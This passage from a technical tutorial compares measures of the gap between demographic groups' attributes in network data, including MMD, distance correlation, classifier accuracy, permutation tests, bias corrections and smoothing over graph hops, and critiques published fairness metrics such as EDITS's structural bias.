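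The main tuning choice is the bandwidth $\sigma$, which sets how far apart two records can be and still count as similar. With $\sigma = 10$, the MMD in the example falls from 0.39 to 0.005 because all records look alike. A very small bandwidth is a problem when no records repeat, because each record then resembles only itself. In the simulations of *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024), tests based on MMD detected real differences noticeably less often at bandwidths of 0.1 and 10 than at moderate values.

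A common rule sets the bandwidth $\sigma$ to the median distance between records in the two groups combined. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) describes this rule and the alternative of choosing the kernel on a separate part of the data. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) uses the median rule because it works well in practice, but notes that theory does not support it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses the mean distance instead and adds up several kernels with different bandwidths. Comparisons between two versions of the same data should use the same bandwidth, or part of any change in the measured gap will come from the bandwidth.

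MMD compares every pair of people. *MCBench* (2025) puts the practical limit for data with 100 attributes at about 10,000 records because of the memory needed to store the table of similarities. For larger data sets, analysts can compute MMD on random samples from each group.

### Distance correlation

Distance correlation needs no bandwidth. Song and Palanisamy use it to compare complete records with group membership. The calculation has four steps:

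- compute the distance between every two people's records, and between their group codes (0 if they share a group, 1 if not);
- in each of these two tables, subtract from every entry its row mean and its column mean, and add the overall mean;
- multiply the two tables entry by entry and average the products, which gives the squared distance covariance;
- divide by the square root of the product of the two tables' own average squares.

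For two groups with shares $p$ and $1-p$, the third step simplifies to

$$dCov^2 = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\big[\,2D_{AB} - D_{AA} - D_{BB}\,\big]$$

where $D_{AB}$ is the average distance between a member of A and a member of B, and $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ are the average distances within the groups. In the home and car example, these are 1, 0.71 and 0.71. The bracket is 0.59, the squared covariance is 0.073, and the squared correlation is 0.28.

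The formula has the same structure as MMD, with distances in place of similarities. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) points out this link to kernel measures and notes that the distance covariance is zero exactly when the records are independent of the group.

Like the Pearson correlation, the result depends on group sizes. If group A made up 90% of the clients in the example, the squared correlation would fall from 0.28 to 0.08. The running time grows with the square of the number of people.

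Song and Palanisamy chose the measure partly because it works in any number of dimensions. But the simple version above is biased upwards when there are many attributes and few people. With two groups of 50 and a very large number of unrelated attributes, the squared correlation approaches 0.10 even though the groups do not differ. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) uses an unbiased version, which can be slightly below zero.

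### Guessing the group

Group separability is how accurately a classifier guesses a person's group from the attributes. The analyst trains the classifier on some of the people and tests it on the rest. The right score is balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error rate, because a classifier that always guesses the larger group in a 90/10 split is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

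As with a single attribute, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV) / 2, where TV is now the total variation between the groups' distributions of complete records. A classifier can exceed this only by chance on the test set. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the groups differ, but low accuracy may only mean that the classifier was too simple.

The choice of classifier matters a lot in the home and car example. Logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the attributes, learns weights of zero and does no better than chance. A small neural network can learn to check whether the two answers match and reach 100% accuracy.

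Like total variation, separability does not measure the size of a difference. If no woman has the same income as any man, the score is perfect even when their incomes differ by only one euro.

Song and Palanisamy use the same method to measure a privacy risk. They assume an attacker who has a published data set, knows some people's sensitive attributes, and trains a graph neural network to infer everyone else's. The attacker also has the edges and the true labels, so the network's accuracy depends on more than the node attributes. To measure the attribute gap alone, the analyst should give the classifier only the node attributes.

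Computing time depends on the model. Fitting a logistic regression takes seconds even on Pokec-z. When there are more attributes than people, a classifier can fit its training data perfectly by chance, so only its accuracy on people outside the training data is informative.

### The effect of unrelated attributes

The next table shows all the measures for the home and car example, before and after adding 25 unrelated yes/no attributes. Each added attribute is "yes" for half of each group, independently of everything else. The figures are for very large groups, and MMD uses the median rule.

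| Measure | Two attributes | With 25 unrelated attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0 | 0 |
| Joint Wasserstein-1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sliced Wasserstein-1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| MMD | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.28 | 0.004 |
| Best possible balanced accuracy | 100% | 100% |

The groups are as easy to tell apart as before, but three of the measures fall close to zero. These measures rely on distances or sums across all attributes, and the 25 new attributes dominate those totals. A small value in a data set with many attributes is therefore weak evidence that the groups are alike.

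The joint Wasserstein distance stays at 1 in theory, but not when measured on a sample. The 25 new attributes have about 33.5 million possible combinations, so with 500 people in each group, almost nobody matches someone in the other group on all of them, and the measured distance mostly reflects chance mismatches. A classifier also needs enough people to find the two attributes that matter among 27.

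### Gaps in learned embeddings

A graph neural network turns each node into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before making a prediction. Some recent papers measure the gap between groups in these embeddings instead of in the recorded attributes.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, present FairGDiff, a model that generates synthetic versions of a network in which edges depend less on the sensitive attribute. They use a method trained without labels to compute a 64-number embedding for each node from its non-sensitive attributes and edges, then measure the Wasserstein distance between the groups' embeddings. This distance falls from 0.838 in the original NBA graph to 0.209 in the synthetic one, and from 2.066 to 0.854 for German Credit.

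These reductions are hard to interpret for two reasons:

- **Scale.** Each graph has its own embeddings, and nothing guarantees that the two sets have the same scale. If the numbers in the second set were half as large, the distance would halve without any change in how well the groups separate. Dividing each distance by the average distance between two nodes in the same graph would help.
- **Dimension.** NBA has 403 players and the embeddings have 64 dimensions. At the worst-case rate above, twice as many players would reduce the sampling error by only about 1%. Wang and colleagues also do not state which order of Wasserstein distance they use or how they compute it.

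*FnRGNN* (Park and Lim, 2025) trains a model to predict a number for each node, such as minutes played per game, and uses MMD during training to penalize differences between the two groups' embeddings. It computes the penalty from 500 sampled nodes per group, which takes about a million comparisons instead of the 4.6 billion needed for the full Pokec-z graph.

They report the gap between the groups' predictions, but not the MMD itself. The gap was larger on all four data sets when they trained without the penalty. For NBA, the Wasserstein distance between the predictions was 0.056 without the penalty and 0.007 with it. This suggests that aligning embeddings helps, but does not show how far apart the embeddings were before or after.

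In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) measure the gap more simply, as the largest distance between the average embeddings of any two groups. They prove that this distance and the spread within the groups together limit how far the groups' average predicted probabilities can differ. For a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, the distance alone limits the difference between the groups' average predictions. In the home and car example, both groups have the average record (0.5, 0.5), so the distance is zero, and only the spread shows that a classifier could still treat the groups differently.

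### More than two groups

Most of the measures above compare two groups. With more than two, the simplest approach is to compare every pair, which takes ten comparisons for five groups and 45 for ten. Dong and colleagues do this with a synthetic network whose first two attributes average −1, 0 and 1 in its three groups. The average gaps are 0.0137 between groups 0 and 1, 0.0110 between groups 1 and 2, and 0.0265 between groups 0 and 2. A report should show the gaps for all the pairs, or at least the largest, because an average over pairs can hide one group that differs from all the others.

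Distance correlation can handle several groups at once. Lee and colleagues give each group its own yes/no column, as with occupations, so that every two groups are equally far apart. A classifier that predicts which of the groups a node belongs to also works, and random guessing would give it a balanced accuracy of one divided by the number of groups.

**Intersections of groups.** Comparing women with men, and then younger with older people, can miss differences between younger women and older women. Suppose a lender has equally many clients in each of four subgroups, with these incomes in thousands of euros:

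| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 60 |
| Men | 60 | 40 |

Half the women earn 40 and half earn 60, and the same is true of the men, the younger clients and the older clients. The income gap is zero by gender and by age, but 20 between younger and older women.

Lee and colleagues discuss this problem in model predictions, where researchers call it fairness gerrymandering. Their example uses COMPAS, a data set on reoffending in the United States. Correcting a model for the difference between white and non-white defendants reduced that difference but left differences by gender and between more detailed ethnic groups.

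They solve this by joining the sensitive attributes into one list per person, such as (gender, age group), and computing the distance covariance between the predictions and that list. If we use incomes instead of predictions, the squared distance correlation in the example is 0 for gender alone, 0 for age alone and 0.28 for the two together. They also test joint distance covariance, but it includes the relationship between the sensitive attributes themselves, so it can be above zero even when the predictions are unrelated to either attribute.

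Song and Palanisamy also use one score for two sensitive attributes. In one of their synthetic data sets, the squared distance correlation was 0.728 with the two sensitive columns and 0.727 without them, because the other attributes carried almost the same information. In another, deleting the columns lowered it from 0.295 to 0.045. A single score does not show which sensitive attribute is responsible, so the analyst still needs the separate comparisons.

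The number of subgroups grows quickly when demographic attributes are combined. Two genders, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60 subgroups, which would leave fewer than 17 of German Credit's 1,000 clients in each, on average.

### Which measures to report together

No single measure covers everything, so a report on two groups should combine three:

- **The gap in each attribute**, from largest to smallest, with the average and the total. This shows where to look first, and the average allows comparison with published figures that use the same scaling.
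- **The sliced Wasserstein-1 distance**, with the number of draws. It can detect differences in how attributes combine, and it uses the same units as the average gap. It also runs on large networks, which the exact joint distance does not. With several sensitive attributes, distance correlation is a better choice.
- **The balanced accuracy of two classifiers** on people who were not in the training data. One should be a logistic regression and the other a model that can combine attributes, such as a neural network. Unlike the distances, their accuracy need not fall when a data set has many unrelated columns.

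For the home and car example, the report would read: "Both attributes have a gap of 0. The sliced Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.37, using 1,000 random draws and attributes coded as 0 or 1. Balanced accuracy is 50% for logistic regression and 100% for a neural network."

If both classifiers predict the group well, single attributes or simple sums of them reveal it, and the list of gaps will often show which attributes are involved. If only the neural network does well, the group information is in more complex combinations of attributes, and correcting the attributes one at a time may not remove it. If neither classifier beats chance but one attribute has a large gap, that attribute is worth checking for a few extreme values.

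## Sampling noise, small groups and uncertain group labels

Two groups drawn at random from the same population usually have different values, so the measured distance between them is usually above zero. Suppose half of a large population earns 20 thousand euros and half earns 40, and an analyst picks two people for group A and two for group B. The Wasserstein-1 distance, in thousands of euros, is 0 in 6 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, 10 in 8 of them and 20 in the other 2, an average of 7.5. The difference in means averages zero because A comes out ahead as often as B, but the distance is never negative, so its errors cannot cancel.

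### How large a gap chance produces

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between the groups' cumulative curves. At any value $x$, the share of a sample of $n$ people at or below $x$ varies around the population's share $F(x)$ with variance $F(x)(1-F(x))/n$, as *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes. For the difference between two independent samples, the variances add. A normally distributed quantity centred on zero has an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times its standard deviation, so the average distance is about

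$$0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}}\int\sqrt{F(x)(1-F(x))}\,dx$$

For a normal distribution, the integral is 1.61 standard deviations. Two samples of 100 therefore differ by 0.80 × √0.02 × 1.61 = 0.18 standard deviations on average.

| Group A | Group B | Average distance by chance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.13 |

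Halving the noise takes four times as many people in both groups. Adding people to the larger group alone soon stops helping.

German Credit has about 310 clients of one gender and 690 of the other. For a yes/no column where half of all clients have a "yes", chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.027 between the two groups. Dong and colleagues published an average gap of 0.0063 for this data set, probably because most columns are nearly the same for everyone or because the normalisation squeezes the values into a range much narrower than 0 to 1. Either way, the figure is hard to judge without a chance level computed on the same scale.

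Small subgroups make the problem much worse. With 60 subgroups of 17 people each and no real differences between them, a typical pair would be about 0.4 standard deviations apart, and the largest of the 1,770 pairwise gaps would usually exceed one standard deviation.

### A permutation test step by step

A permutation test estimates the chance level from the analyst's own data, whatever the shape of the distribution. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, describe the standard procedure:

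1. Compute the distance between the two groups.
2. Pool everyone's records and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between these new groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Find the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original one.

This share is the p-value. The usual formula, given for example in *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), adds one to both the count and the number of shuffles, so that the original grouping counts as one of the possible groupings. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

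When the groups are very small, the analyst can check every split. In the earlier example, one group had incomes of 20, 30, 40 and 50, the other had incomes of 30, 40, 50 and 80, and the distance between them was 15. There are 70 ways to divide these eight people into two groups of four. The distance is 15 in 54 of them, 20 in 12 and 25 in 4. Every split gives a distance of at least 15, so the p-value is 1.

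The lender's six clients show the opposite problem. Every man earns more than every woman, but there are only 20 ways to split six clients into two groups of three, and two of them (the real split and its mirror image) give the maximum distance of 30. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, the smallest this test can give for three women and three men.

The permutation test checks whether two distributions are the same. DiCiccio and colleagues warn that analysts often use it to check something narrower, such as whether the means are equal, and that it can then fail badly. Suppose 100 people in one group have a standard deviation of 3, 900 in the other have a standard deviation of 1, and the means are equal. Shuffling mixes the groups and understates how much the small group's mean varies. A test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise one about 36% of the time. The remedy is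 to divide the difference in means by its standard error, computed separately for the real data and for each shuffle.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much an estimate might vary from sample to sample. For two groups of 100, the analyst draws 100 people from group A with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and does the same for group B. The analyst then computes the gap between the two resampled groups, repeats the process 1,000 times, and reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gaps as a 95% interval.

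A bootstrap interval works well for the difference in means but badly for a distance close to zero. The original sample already contains noise, and resampling adds the same amount again. If two groups of 100 come from the same normal distribution, the measured distance averages 0.18 standard deviations and the bootstrap distances average about 0.26. The interval will almost never include the true value, zero.

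The distance's upward bias shrinks when the gap between groups is large. If one group's values are mostly above the other's, the distance nearly equals the difference in means, which has no upward bias. A sensible combination is a bootstrap interval for the difference in means and a permutation test for the distance.

### Correcting the upward bias

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same bias when comparing a model's performance across many groups. They show that the variance of the measured rates is, on average, the true variance plus the groups' average squared standard error. If 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 0.8, the measured variance averages 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032 instead of zero. Their correction subtracts the estimated average squared standard error from the measured variance and sets negative results to zero.

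The same idea applies to a yes/no attribute in two groups. Suppose 30% of 20 people in group A and 60% of 20 in group B own their home. The squared gap is 0.09, and the squared standard errors are 0.3 × 0.7 / 20 = 0.0105 and 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.012. Subtracting both from the squared gap leaves 0.0675, and taking the square root gives a gap of 0.26 instead of 0.30.

When bootstrapping the variance between groups, the analyst has to subtract the noise from both the original sampling and the resampling, which Lum and colleagues call double correction. In their simulation of 100 groups with the same true rate, none of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero with a single correction or none, while 99.7% did with double correction. When the true rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time without correction, 68% with one correction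 and 95% with two.

The correction changed their conclusion on real data. They trained a model on US census records to predict high income and compared its true positive rate across age groups and racial groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences, but the double-corrected ones included zero.

The usual estimate of maximum mean discrepancy needs no correction, because it excludes each person's similarity to themselves. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, also give an estimate that includes it and is biased upwards. Suppose that in both groups the four combinations of owning a home and owning a car are equally common, so the true discrepancy is zero. With 10 people per group and a bandwidth of 1, the biased estimate of the squared discrepancy averages 0.071, almost half the 0.155 found earlier for groups that did not overlap at all.

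The Wasserstein-1 distance has no equally simple correction. Subtracting the permutation test's average distance works when the groups are alike, but it removes too much when they differ. If two groups of 100 are one standard deviation apart, the measured distance is already about right, and the subtraction would lower it to about 0.8 standard deviations. Reporting the measured distance alongside the chance level is better.

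### Why smoothing leaves fewer independent values

Everything so far assumes that each person's value is independent of the others, but smoothing breaks this assumption because neighbours share inputs. In the lender's network, clients 1 and 2 both average over clients 1, 2 and 3, so their smoothed incomes are always identical. Clients 3 and 4 share two inputs, so their smoothed incomes would have a correlation of 0.58 even if all six incomes were independent.

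Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, expresses the loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + b/\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the values and $b$ is the sum of a person's covariances with everyone else, averaged over all people. Suppose each group of 100 consists of 20 circles of five friends, and each person is linked to the other four in their circle and no one else. After smoothing, all five friends in a circle have the same value, so $b = 4\sigma^2$ and the effective sample size is 100 / 5 = 20.

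Smoothing does not change the group means in this example, but it cuts the spread within the groups by more than half. A chance difference between the means is therefore 2.2 times as large relative to the spread. A permutation test that shuffles the 200 group labels and compares means at the 5% level would give a false positive about 38% of the time.

Values can also depend on each other before smoothing, because friends tend to resemble or influence one another. Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, simulated networks of 200 people and computed 95% intervals for the mean as if the values were independent. As dependence grew, the share of intervals containing the true mean fell below 70%. In a second simulation, they gave people two unrelated variables that both followed the network, and a regression showed a false link between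 them in 29% of cases instead of the expected 5%. Under sensitive homophily, group membership follows the network too, so an attribute that spreads between friends can differ between groups by chance more often than a standard test assumes.

Lee and Ogburn use Moran's I to check for such dependence. It is calculated by multiplying the two linked people's deviations from the overall mean, averaging these products over all edges and dividing by the variance. It is 0.57 for the incomes in the lender's data, and would average −0.2 if the same incomes were assigned to people at random.

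### Three ways to shuffle

On a network, the analyst can shuffle the data in three ways to answer three different questions. The last column of the table shows how often each shuffle gives the lender's clients a smoothed income gap of at least 26.7, which is their actual gap with row-normalised weights that include the node itself.

| What the analyst shuffles | What stays the same | Question | Gap of 26.7 or more |
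|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels | Edges and everyone's attributes | Could labels handed out at random give this gap? | 2 of 20 |
| Attributes across all nodes, then smooths again | Edges and group labels | Could attributes unrelated to groups and edges give this gap? | 12 of 720 |
| Attributes within each group, then smooths again | Edges, group labels and the attribute gap | Does it matter which members of a group hold which values? | 6 of 36 |

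Shuffling the group labels is the usual test before smoothing. After smoothing, it causes the false alarms described above because it scatters labels that were clustered in the network. Shuffling the original attributes across all nodes and then smoothing again keeps the labels clustered and recreates the shared inputs. This assumes that the original attributes were unrelated to the edges. If Moran's I shows that they were related, the estimated chance level will usually be too low. Lee and Ogburn offer no general solution for this, although with data from many separate networks, each network can be treated as an independent cluster.

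The smoothed gap averages 24.2 over the 36 arrangements of incomes within groups, so most of the actual gap of 26.7 follows from the two groups' incomes and the pattern of edges. The other 2.5 depends on which node in each group has which income. Shuffling within groups does not test whether the groups differ, because it leaves each group's set of incomes unchanged.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution*, applied this kind of shuffle to nodes with the same true label instead of the same demographic group. The shuffle consistently raised the accuracy of a graph convolutional network but did not change the accuracy of a model that doesn't use edges. Which nodes in a class have which attributes can therefore matter even when the distribution of attributes in each class stays the same.

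### Wrong group labels

Suppose two groups are the same size and 10% of the labels in each are wrong. The people labelled A are then 90% A and 10% B, and those labelled B are 90% B and 10% A. If the true means are 35 and 50, the measured means are 36.5 and 48.5, and the gap shrinks from 15 to 12.

If a share $a$ of the people labelled A belong to B and a share $b$ of those labelled B belong to A, the measured gap is $(1-a-b)$ times the true one. The same is true of the Wasserstein-1 distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, because the label errors multiply the difference between the groups' cumulative curves by this factor at every value.

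Mislabelling shrinks the measured gap more when the groups differ in size. If A has 900 people, B has 100 and 10% of each are mislabelled, then 90 people from B and 90 from A are labelled B. Half of the B labels are wrong, and the measured gap is 49% of the true one. An analyst who knows the error rates, for example from a subset of people who stated their group, can correct the measured gap by dividing it by this factor, here 0.49.

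This only works if labeling errors are unrelated to the attribute. In the example with eight incomes, suppose an analyst guesses group B for everyone who earns more than 45. The guessed groups have mean incomes of 32 and 60, a gap of 28 instead of 15. Inferring group membership from the attribute being measured can therefore create much of the gap.

Some systems give each person a probability of belonging to a group instead of a label. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) gives formulas for the error this causes when measuring disparities in a model's performance. The error can be substantial when the average probabilities are far from the true group proportions. If the accuracy of the probabilities is unknown, the analyst can calculate the error for a range of plausible accuracies.

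### Graphs with few or no group labels

Recent methods for training fairer models on graphs with missing group labels either predict the labels or avoid using them. In *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) present FairGLite, which predicts the labels from attributes and edges and gives uncertain predictions less weight. They note that members of disadvantaged groups may be less willing to disclose their group. However, they hide the labels of a random 40% of the training and validation nodes, so their experiments do not test the case where some groups disclose less often than others. They also keep every label in the test set, so an organisation without labels could not check its own model in the same way.

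Their results for the NBA data are also too noisy to rank methods. The statistical parity difference is 0.032 for FairGLite and 0.063 for an ordinary graph convolutional network. The test set has about 120 players, with roughly 30 in the smaller group. With groups this small, predicting each player's salary class by coin toss would give an average difference of about 0.08.

Predicting missing group labels does not always reduce the difference between groups. In the same experiments, the difference on Credit Defaulter was 0.123 with Dai and Wang's method, which predicts missing labels, and 0.117 with the ordinary network. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that such methods need enough known labels to train the predictor.

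In *FairGE*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) replace missing labels with zeros and prove that, after many rounds of adding up neighbours' values, the padded column is as similar to the true labels as the complete column would be. But repeated rounds push almost any starting column towards the same pattern, which depends only on the edges, so the result does not show that the missing labels have been recovered. Padding is also unsuitable for measuring a gap, because zero is the code for one of the groups. With groups of equal size and 40% of labels missing at random, the measured gap would shrink by 29%.

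*Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses no group labels in training. For the people a model misclassifies, it examines the gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error reacts to small changes. If the gradients form two separate peaks, it treats the distance between them as a sign of bias. On German Credit, the two genders' gradients barely overlapped. On Pokec-z, the two regions' gradients overlapped completely, so they gave no information about the groups. Even where there are two peaks, the analyst cannot tell which group is which, or whether the peaks reflect gender rather than some other division.

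An organisation without group labels could instead measure an attribute gap by asking a random sample of people for their group. With 400 answers from each group, the chance level for a normally distributed attribute would be 0.09 standard deviations. Comparing the recorded attributes of people who answer and people who refuse would help show whether refusals distort the result.

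## Measuring the gap after smoothing

The smoothed gap uses the same measures as the attribute gap, applied to averaged values. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the weights. If the lender already knows which model it will use, these should be that model's weights.
2. Choose the number of hops, which is how many times to repeat the smoothing. A model with two layers smooths twice, so two hops match it.
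3. Scale the attributes and smooth each column.
4. Recompute the measures for the same groups.

The first two choices can change the result a lot, so a smoothed gap means little without them.

### Eight incomes on two networks

In the first income example, the members of group A earn 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand euros, those of group B earn 30, 40, 50 and 80 thousand, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is 15 thousand euros. Suppose each person has two neighbours, and smoothing replaces each person's income with the mean of their own income and their two neighbours' incomes.

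In the first network, each group forms its own ring, with members connected in order of income and the highest earner connected to the lowest. The person in A who earns 20 has neighbours who earn 30 and 50, so their smoothed income is (20 + 30 + 50) / 3 = 33.3.

In the second network, all eight people form one ring that alternates between the groups: A 20, B 30, A 30, B 40, A 40, B 50, A 50, B 80. The person in group A with an income of 20 now has neighbors with incomes of 30 and 80, so their smoothed income is 43.3.

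| | Group A | Group B | Wasserstein-1 | Best single cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before smoothing | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30, 40, 50, 80 | 15 | 5 of 8 correct |
| Separate rings | 30, 33.3, 36.7, 40 | 40, 50, 53.3, 56.7 | 15 | 7 of 8 correct |
| Alternating ring | 33.3, 43.3, 43.3, 60 | 26.7, 36.7, 46.7, 50 | 6.67 | 5 of 8 correct |

In the separate rings, each person's income is averaged only with incomes from their own group, so the group means stay at 35 and 50 and the Wasserstein-1 distance stays at 15. But incomes within each group move closer together, so the groups now barely overlap. A single income cut-off now identifies the group correctly for seven people instead of five, and the standardised gap triples from 0.84 to 2.53. An analyst who looked only at the Wasserstein-1 distance would miss this change.

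A graph neural network multiplies the smoothed values by learned weights, so it can stretch a narrow range of incomes as much as the task requires.

In the alternating ring, two thirds of each person's smoothed income comes from the other group, so group A's mean goes from 15 below group B's to 5 above it (45 against 40). The distance falls to 6.67 but does not show that the order of the means has reversed.

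The gaps before and after smoothing are comparable only if they use the same scaling. In the separate rings, repeating min-max normalisation on the smoothed incomes would make the scaled gap appear to grow from 0.25 to 0.56.

Smoothing treats each column separately, so the average gap over all attributes can still be zero when the columns together reveal the group. In the earlier home and car example, clients in group A own both or neither, and clients in group B own exactly one. Suppose the clients form random circles of five people from the same group, and each person averages over the whole circle. The share of home owners in a circle then equals the share of car owners in group A, while the two shares add up to 1 in group B. Neither share can be exactly half in a circle of five, so the two columns together still determine the group, although each column has the same distribution in both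 groups.

### How much weight a person's own value gets

The next table repeats the calculation with different weights. The rest of the weight goes to the two neighbours in equal parts.

| Own weight | Separate rings: distance | Alternating ring: distance | Alternating ring: mean of B minus mean of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1/2 | 15 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 15 | 6.67 | −5 |
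| 0 (neighbours only) | 15 | 15 | −15 |

In the separate rings, the weight a node gives its own value doesn't affect the distance between the groups. In the alternating ring, smoothing can remove most of the gap, depending on this weight, but if it uses only the neighbours' values, the groups swap averages and the distance is 15 again.

An analyst who does not yet know which model will use the data should therefore compute the smoothed gap with at least two sets of weights. If the results differ as much as they do in the alternating ring, a single figure is not enough to describe the network's smoothed gap.

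### Several hops

Smoothing the smoothed incomes again brings in people two edges away. With weights of one third, the results are as follows.

| Hops | Separate rings: distance | Separate rings: best cut-off | Alternating ring: distance | Alternating ring: mean of B minus mean of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5 of 8 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 7 of 8 | 6.67 | −5 |
| 2 | 15 | 8 of 8 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

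After two hops in the separate rings, every smoothed income in B is higher than every one in A. In the alternating ring, the group with the higher mean changes at every hop.

Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, argue against combining hops in one score because it hides the distance at which a disparity arises. They study link prediction, the task of predicting which people will connect. Their k-hop structural bias measures the share of people exactly $k$ edges away from each person who belong to a given group. It averages this share over the people in each group and reports the largest difference between two groups.

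In the lender's network, women make up 89% of a woman's direct contacts on average and 17% of a man's, so the bias at one hop is 0.72. At two hops, women make up 0% of a woman's contacts and 56% of a man's, so the bias is 0.56 in the opposite direction. Averaging over both distances would make the network look much more mixed than its direct contacts are.

This measure uses only the edges and the group labels, so it describes who could influence whom, not what they earn. It also differs from smoothing twice, which includes some of each person's own value and their direct neighbours' values. It can help explain why a smoothed gap changes sharply from one hop to the next.

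### The structural bias metric of EDITS

Dong and colleagues define structural bias as an increase in the difference between groups in any attribute when its values spread along the network's edges. They illustrate this with two synthetic networks of 500 men and 500 women, each with two attributes.

In the first, the attributes average 1.5 for men and −1.5 for women, and edges form at random, about two per person. Smoothing brings the groups closer together.

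In the second case, both groups have the same distribution, but the edges depend on the values. The men with the highest totals form one community, the women with the lowest totals form another, and everyone else forms a third. Before smoothing, the remaining men's lower values offset those of the men with the highest totals, and the remaining women's higher values offset those of the women with the lowest. Smoothing averages the remaining men and women together, which removes these offsets, so the two groups' distributions then differ.

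To measure this on real data, Dong and colleagues first combine each person's own value with the neighbours' values:

$$P_{norm} = \alpha A_{norm} + (1-\alpha) I$$

They then add up several hops in a propagation matrix, apply it to the normalised attributes, and take the average Wasserstein-1 distance over the columns of the result:

$$M_H = \beta_1 P_{norm} + \beta_2 P_{norm}^2 + \dots + \beta_H P_{norm}^H, \qquad R = M_H X_{norm}$$

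$$b_{stru} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} W_1(R_m^0, R_m^1)$$

The parts are:

- $A_{norm}$ holds the symmetric weights without the node itself, $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ for each edge.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every value as it is.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the neighbours, and $1-\alpha$ is the weight on the person's own value. Dong and colleagues use 0.5.
- $H$ is the number of hops.
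- $\beta_h$ is the weight of hop $h$. They recommend weights that do not increase with distance, so that close contacts count at least as much as distant ones.
- $R_m^0$ and $R_m^1$ are the values in column $m$ of $R$ for the two groups.

Among the lender's six clients, the income gap is 30 thousand euros before smoothing. With $\alpha = 0.5$, smoothing narrows it to 25.8 thousand after one hop and 22.9 thousand after two. But with $H = 2$ and $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$, the metric adds the two sets of smoothed incomes, so the gap in the sums is 48.7 thousand, or 1.62 times the original gap.

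Dividing $R$ by the sum of the $\beta$ weights solves this problem. In the example, the sum is 2 and the gap becomes 24.3, which an analyst can compare with the original 30.

The metric also differs from the definition in two ways. It is above zero whenever the smoothed distributions differ, even if smoothing narrowed the gap. And because it averages over the columns, narrowing gaps in some attributes can hide a widening gap in another. To apply the definition as written, the analyst has to compare each column's gap before and after smoothing.

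### The published values

Dong and colleagues report these averages for the original, uncorrected data:

| Data set | Attribute gap | Structural bias | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.00633 | 0.0104 | 1.64 |
| Credit Defaulter | 0.00246 | 0.00445 | 1.81 |
| Recidivism | 0.00095 | 0.00110 | 1.16 |

The ratio of structural bias to the attribute gap is between 1.16 and 1.93 in all six of the paper's data sets. In Pokec-z, Pokec-n and UCSD34, the attribute gap is about 0.0005, so structural bias is at most about 0.001, a tenth of German Credit's.

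These ratios are not enough to show that smoothing widened the gap everywhere, because Dong and colleagues do not state the $H$ and $\beta$ behind them. They use $H = 2$ to illustrate their method, but only as an example. The sample logs in their code repository show the same results but not the settings. Anyone reproducing the figures should take the settings from the code and state them.

In their synthetic network with three groups, edges run mostly within groups, so smoothing should leave the differences between the group means almost unchanged. Yet the structural bias for the three pairs of groups is 1.86, 1.85 and 1.84 times the attribute gap. These nearly equal ratios suggest that the hop weights add up to a little under 2 and account for most of the increase.

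If the same weights apply to the real data, smoothing narrowed the average gap by about a tenth in German Credit and by more than a third in Recidivism, and hardly changed it in Credit Defaulter. If the weights add up to 1, smoothing widened the gap in all three. The published ratios are consistent with either assumption.

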